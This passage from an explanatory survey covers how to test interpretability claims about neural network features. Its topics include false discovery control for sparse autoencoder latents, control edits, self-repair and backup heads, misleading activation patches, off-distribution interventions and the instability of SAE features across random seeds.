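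The simplest adjustment for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. This widens the Hoeffding margin at 400 runs from 0.068 to 0.13. The correction limits the chance of even one false discovery, which is often stricter than necessary and can miss many real effects. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false discoveries among everything selected, for example at 10%.

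Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but, once the real latents are known, no connection to the label. Enkhbayar trained a classifier on the real latents and their knockoffs together, then subtracted the size of each knockoff's coefficient from that of the real latent to get a score $W_j$. An inert latent is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of latents below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many inert ones lie above $t$, and the method uses the smallest $t$ for which

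$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 latents as related to whether a review was positive. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can also miss the threshold because its signal is weak. The guarantee depends on treating the latents' strengths as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation for numbers that are often zero. Most importantly, the method tests only whether a latent is associated with the label, which, as Guo and colleagues' theorem implies, does not show what would happen if someone changed the latent.

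Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tests latents by ablation instead. For each latent, paired runs with and without the ablation feed a betting process like the one above. The winnings are an e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) defines as a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, in this case that the model does not need the latent. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), e-values are well suited to repeated looks at the data and to many tests that depend on one another. Tests of SAE latents usually depend on one another because the latents are active on the same texts.

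The e-BH procedure keeps the false discovery rate among $K$ latents to at most $\alpha$. It finds the largest $k$ for which the top $k$ e-values are all at least $K/(k\alpha)$, then selects those $k$ latents. Khera tested 89 latents on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small with $\alpha = 0.05$ and found six, so each of the six must have had an e-value of at least $89/(6 \times 0.05) \approx 297$. Five of them already had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs found none on the same data, but they test for association, which is a different question.

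On an artificial task where the right answers were known, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it was more likely to find latents with larger effects. This suggests that its selections are trustworthy, but that the 83 latents it did not select may include some the model uses.

### The parts of a sound test

A researcher should write down the prediction before making the edit, because almost any result looks reasonable afterwards. For instance, the drop in accuracy on petrol pumps in Flovik's tower experiment has at least two explanations, and neither was written down beforehand. The prediction should also be one that people could not have made as well without the feature. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the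 model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. A correct prediction from a feature is therefore more impressive when a forecaster without access to the feature gets it wrong.

Inputs used to choose or name a feature should not also be used to test it. Among 16,384 inert latents, the largest measured effect will typically be nearly four standard errors above zero, purely because it is the largest of so many noisy measurements. On new inputs, that latent's expected effect is zero. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) sets a good example by training SAEs on 60% of its data, naming latents on another 20% and testing them on the last 20%.

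Control edits of equal size are necessary because any large enough change does damage. That paper took latents that were much more active than usual before a particular token, ablated them, and checked whether predictions of that token suffered more than other predictions. The controls were latents linked to other tokens but active about as often and as strongly. Of the 405 chosen latents, 45% passed the test, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The names were informative, but more than half failed the test, even though the naming method had correctly rejected all 16 artificial latents designed to fool it.

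Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the test, so a test also needs positive controls, which are edits that ought to succeed. As positive controls, *Null Controls* used directions computed from the gradient of the token's logit. In the two SAEs from its smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the latents. In the larger model, the positive controls often had the wrong effect, so a failure there is weaker evidence about the latent.

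An untrained network is another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish when the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. It warns that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If a method explains a random network as well as it explains the trained one, its explanation is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

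Testing a range of edit strengths produces a dose–response curve. If the latent has the role its label describes, the effect should grow with the strength of the edit, and reversing the edit should usually reverse the effect. A result that appears only at strengths where control edits also cause general damage is weak evidence. A summary such as SALVE's $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$ is therefore most useful alongside the full curve.

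Experiments need to measure off-target effects because an edit can change the intended behaviour for the wrong reason. If suppressing a tower feature lowers accuracy on every kind of building, the feature is probably broader than its name. But an edit with few side effects may be too weak. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (Canby et al.) found a trade-off between how completely an intervention changes its target and how well it preserves other properties, and none of the leading methods it tested did both consistently. A report should therefore give the effects on the target and on other properties at the same intervention strength.

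Finally, necessity and sufficiency need separate tests. A feature is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. Suppose a classifier has two tower latents and either is enough for the answer "church". Removing one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, although adding either produces the answer. If the classifier instead needs both, removing one removes the answer, but adding one alone does not produce it. SHIFT's ablations tested whether the classifier needed the gender latents, whereas Asiaee's patches tested whether a few heads were enough to restore an answer.

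The two tests often disagree. *Null Controls* found that 65% of latents had the predicted effect when switched on where they were normally inactive, 45% had the predicted effect when ablated, and 70% passed at least one test. These figures imply that about 40% passed both, 25% passed only when switched on, and 5% passed only when ablated. A latent that passes only when switched on may be unnecessary because the model has a backup for it.

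A claim that a feature is necessary should also include the size of the effect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents that each represent a single word. This lowered the word's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, a statistically significant drop in each after correction for multiple tests. However, the average drop was only 0.063 for latents that represent ordinary nouns, compared with 0.522 for numbers and digits, and just 13% of the ordinary-noun latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. The results also depended on the type of SAE. With one family of SAEs, the word's rank among the model's predictions returned to within a factor of two of its original position in 96 to 98% of cases, so the model could largely do without the latent that supposedly represented the word.

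## How an intervention can give the wrong answer

If ablating a latent has little effect on a model's behaviour, the model may never have relied on it much, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its loss. We can't tell which from the ablation alone. An intervention can also give false support to a hypothesis if the edit produces the predicted behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

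### When other components make up for the loss

In self-repair, later components change their output in a way that offsets an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through other components. If nothing compensates, replacing the head's output with one from unrelated text should lower the logit by about that amount. They define

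$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head's direct effect on the logit is 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in many late heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that ablating a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

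Some of this requires no compensating component. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final activation by a scale $S$ that grows with the activation's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the activation, so the scale falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5, and the scale before ablation divided by the scale after, $S/S'$, is 1.02. Ablation then changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling might explain 30% of self-repair. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale fell every time they set the head's output to zero, but only 91% of the time when they replaced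 it with the head's output on other text.

Ablation can badly understate a component's role when other components compensate for its loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Ablating the circuit's three main name-mover heads changes the gap between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

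Their remedy measures the effect of ablating each remaining head $u$ twice, once with the main set $\mathcal{S}$ in place and once without it:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \mathcal{S}\text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \mathcal{S}\text{ present})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. The score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the backups no longer stood out. In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the selected heads at their normal outputs. The model's preference for the right name fell sharply, so the selected heads do perform the repair. However, the method only works if researchers already know the main heads. The 94% figure also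 somewhat overstates how well the score works, because researchers had originally identified the backups in a similar way, by what changed after the same removal.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backup components are inactive until another component is removed. Suppose one component adds 4 points to the margin for the right answer, a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 1.5, and everything else adds 2. The margin is 4.5. Neutralising the first component also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the margin falls to 2, a drop of 2.5 rather than 4. The smaller drop makes the neuron look like a backup, although it follows the same rule before and after the intervention.

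To tell the two accounts apart, they turned the first component's signal down by degrees while four language models judged statements true or false. At $\lambda = 1$ the component has its normal activation, at $-1$ the activation from an opposite version of the statement, and at 0 the midpoint. They propose that a later unit $r$ contributes

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A backup that switches on would produce a flat line followed by a rise, while a counterweight produces a straight line with a negative slope. Of 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

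This is good evidence of steady opposition in these cases, although five strengths are too few to rule out a gentle curve, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units in the four larger models because they promote or suppress true-or-false words. The dispute matters in practice because researchers could look for a counterweight before any ablation. It is already active in the intact model, and its slope was related to how closely its weights lined up with the first component's output. But Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until someone removes the main one.

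Ablation can also miss a component without any compensation at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that patching and ablation measure different quantities. Let component $i$ add $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ to a score whose sign decides the answer. Patching it from input $A$ into input $B$, or ablating it on $B$, changes the score by

$$\text{patch: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\big), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$$

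Suppose two components each add 1 on input $A$ and −0.5 on input $B$, so the score on $B$ is −1. Patching in either component's value from $A$ raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer, but ablating either one raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. As with the classifier that had two tower latents, each component looks sufficient but not necessary. Ablating both together would also reveal the redundancy.

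The same result applies to some weight edits, because projecting one direction out of a head's output matrix deletes exactly one such term. But ablating a head also changes the input to the feed-forward part of its own layer, an interaction this simple model leaves out. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the simple model's predictions were worse where that interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations.

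### Patching a pathway the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. If we patch along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The patch uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

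They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a likely case in GPT-2 small. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, produces the output a hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis here was that a direction in layer 8 encodes which of the two names comes first. As a check, they split each learned direction into a part that the next weight matrix maps to zero and a connected part that affects its output, then patched only the connected part. In the table, a fall of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer scores the right name higher than the wrong one.

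| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction within it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction within it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the feed-forward direction's effect, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. A ROME edit could therefore insert a fact through a dormant pathway, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not found them.

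In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, the developers of DAS (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They applied the check to the third unit of the toy network, the one that carries the signal, and found that its connected part kept only 20% of the effect, so the check would reject the right answer.

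That figure depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues patched with the connected part of the direction, which is shorter than the original. When it is rescaled to length one, as is usual when patching a direction, the patch gives an output of 5 and keeps the whole effect. But the misleading direction also passes the check, because this network has a single output and the connected parts of both directions lie along the same line. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check can't identify the correct direction here, though not for the reason they give. The check should be more informative in GPT-2, where the next matrix reads hundreds of directions.

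Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the GPT-2 experiment. The model gets 91.6% of these prompts right, so they consider a direction that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component that shifts the model's preference by half still matters, because three such components together would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply return the second fact's answer, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

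Patching the whole activation provides a simpler warning sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the output. Patching along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

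$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

With $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$, the whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. If $w$ is $(0,1)$ instead, the whole patch has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is another example of the dormant pathway.

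Training that rewards larger effects favours that halfway direction. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, one direction learned by DAS changed the output three times as much as patching the entire final activation. Most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input. By this standard, even the score of the successful residual stream direction in the table is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole. The direction may still be right, but the extra 17 points are not evidence for it.

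### Activations that no input produces

A patch can combine values that never occur together. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the disc's rightmost point and the second from its topmost point gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this kind of patching can produce points outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

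They also tested three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS. With each method, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. Steering can move activations even further from natural ones. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the activations they had observed.

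An intervention that pushes activations outside their natural range is harmless if the change does not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues describe a small ReLU network in which such an intervention is misleading. Natural examples of class A activate the first or second of three hidden units, and natural examples of class B activate none. Adding the difference between the class averages to one of the B examples makes the network classify it as A, but only by activating the third unit, which no natural example activates. An experimenter who checked only the classification would count the intervention as a success. Comparing the active units with those active on natural inputs would reveal the problem.

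One correction is to move the edited activation to the nearest average of natural class-A activations. In this network, the switch to A then disappears, which confirms that the switch depended on the unnatural state. However, the network doesn't classify the corrected activation as A even though it lies midway between the two natural A examples. An average of natural activations may not itself be natural, so a null result after this correction is also hard to interpret.

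Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to the average of natural activations with the same values of the hypothesised variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting alignments worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

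In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on a billion activations. After steering, they added noise to the activation and let the diffusion model remove it, which moved the activation back towards its natural range. Across 500 SAE directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this made the output express the intended concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. Some latents may therefore seem to steer badly only because steering pushes the activation out of its natural range. But denoising can also change other features, so a hypothesis test would have to apply the same denoising to its control edits.

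Even a straight path between two natural activations can leave the natural range if natural activations lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model between states in which its predictions followed normal distributions with different means. A straight path made the predictions spread too widely when the mean reached 500, while a path along the curve kept the spread nearly constant. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found the same pattern on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. A dose–response curve can therefore look irregular at intermediate strengths even if the feature is real, because the straight path left the natural range.

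### Latents that change with the random seed

Even if an edit is sound, the latent it changes may be an arbitrary result of how the SAE was initialized. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with the ReLU and sparsity penalty described earlier were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

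The result of an ablation can depend on which SAE is used, as an invented example shows. Suppose the activation is $(3,1)$ and the output is its first number. One SAE has latents along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and ablating them separately lowers the output by 3 and 0 respectively. Another has latents along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which represent the same activation as $(2,2) + (1,-1)$, and ablating them separately lowers the output by 2 and 1. A single feature appears to control the output in the first SAE, while two features appear to share control in the second. Yet ablating both latents together lowers the output by 3 with either SAE.

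Real SAEs may often differ in this way. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. Unstable latents did not recur individually, but they were concentrated in regions of the activation space that recurred across runs. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while unstable ones mainly responded to rare surface forms. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled distinct latents from several runs to build SAEs that were more stable and explained as much of the variance.

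A single SAE can also mislead by dividing one concept among several latents (feature splitting). For example, a larger dictionary might replace one tower latent with separate latents for round and square towers. Ablating the round-tower latent would then have little effect on how most churches are classified, even if the classifier relied heavily on towers.

In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. Suppose a cathedral's activation is the sum of a "church" direction and a perpendicular "cathedral" direction, each with length one. Two separate latents would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing midway between them can rebuild the same activation with a strength of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The church latent is then inactive on cathedrals. Ablating it there changes nothing, and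 a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network recognises cathedrals without using the church direction.

Looking for Flovik's tower feature in other SAEs is therefore only a first step. A researcher could then ablate the closest latent in each SAE, and after that all the tower-related latents together. If ablating the group has the same effect in each SAE but ablating the individual latents does not, the evidence supports a claim about the region the latents span rather than a single tower feature.

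### Explanations that pass the same test

Two explanations can both pass an intervention test even if they disagree about what a network computes. This can happen when we test the input layer of the network that adds three numbers, where the network holds $(x, y, z)$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $x+y$, and a rival hypothesis is that it first computes $y+z$. The base input is $(1,2,3)$ and the donor input is $(4,5,8)$.

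| Hypothesis | Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x+y$ first | $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (4, 5, 3) | 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $y+z$ first | $(0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, 6, 7) | 14 | 1 + 13 = 14 |

Both hypotheses pass for every pair of inputs as long as the later layers add whatever numbers they receive, even though the network has not added anything at this point. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about the toy network that copies its input. They compare it to computing $x - x + x$, and there are two ways to describe that computation as copying $x$. Makelov and colleagues agree that the line between faithful and dormant directions is artificial in their toy example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that this matters less in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix separate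 components. Grant and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues, among others, for evidence that circuits and features can be redundant.

The problem gets worse when the alignment between the hypothesis and the network can take any form. Suppose a network receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, and the hypothesis is that it computes whether they differ. No weighted sum of the input bits gives this answer. But a researcher can translate $(a, b)$ into the pair "whether they differ" and $b$, replace the first entry with the one from another input, and translate back, without the translation losing any information. The network will then give the predicted answer every time. Because the translation itself computed whether the bits differ, the test doesn't show where the network computes this.

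According to Grant and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear alignment can match any high-level model to a network. One response is to allow only linear alignments, as in DAS and the work of Grant and colleagues. This rules out the translation of the two bits, but both hypotheses about the sum used linear directions and still passed. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues also found that a linear alignment sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that the alignment may itself learn the task.

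Testing at several layers can distinguish between some rival hypotheses. Suppose a later layer of the adding network holds only $x+y$ and $z$. Patching $x+y$ there still gives 12, as the first hypothesis predicts. But no patch at that layer could match the rival's predictions for every pair of inputs, because the layer no longer holds $y$ separately from $x$.
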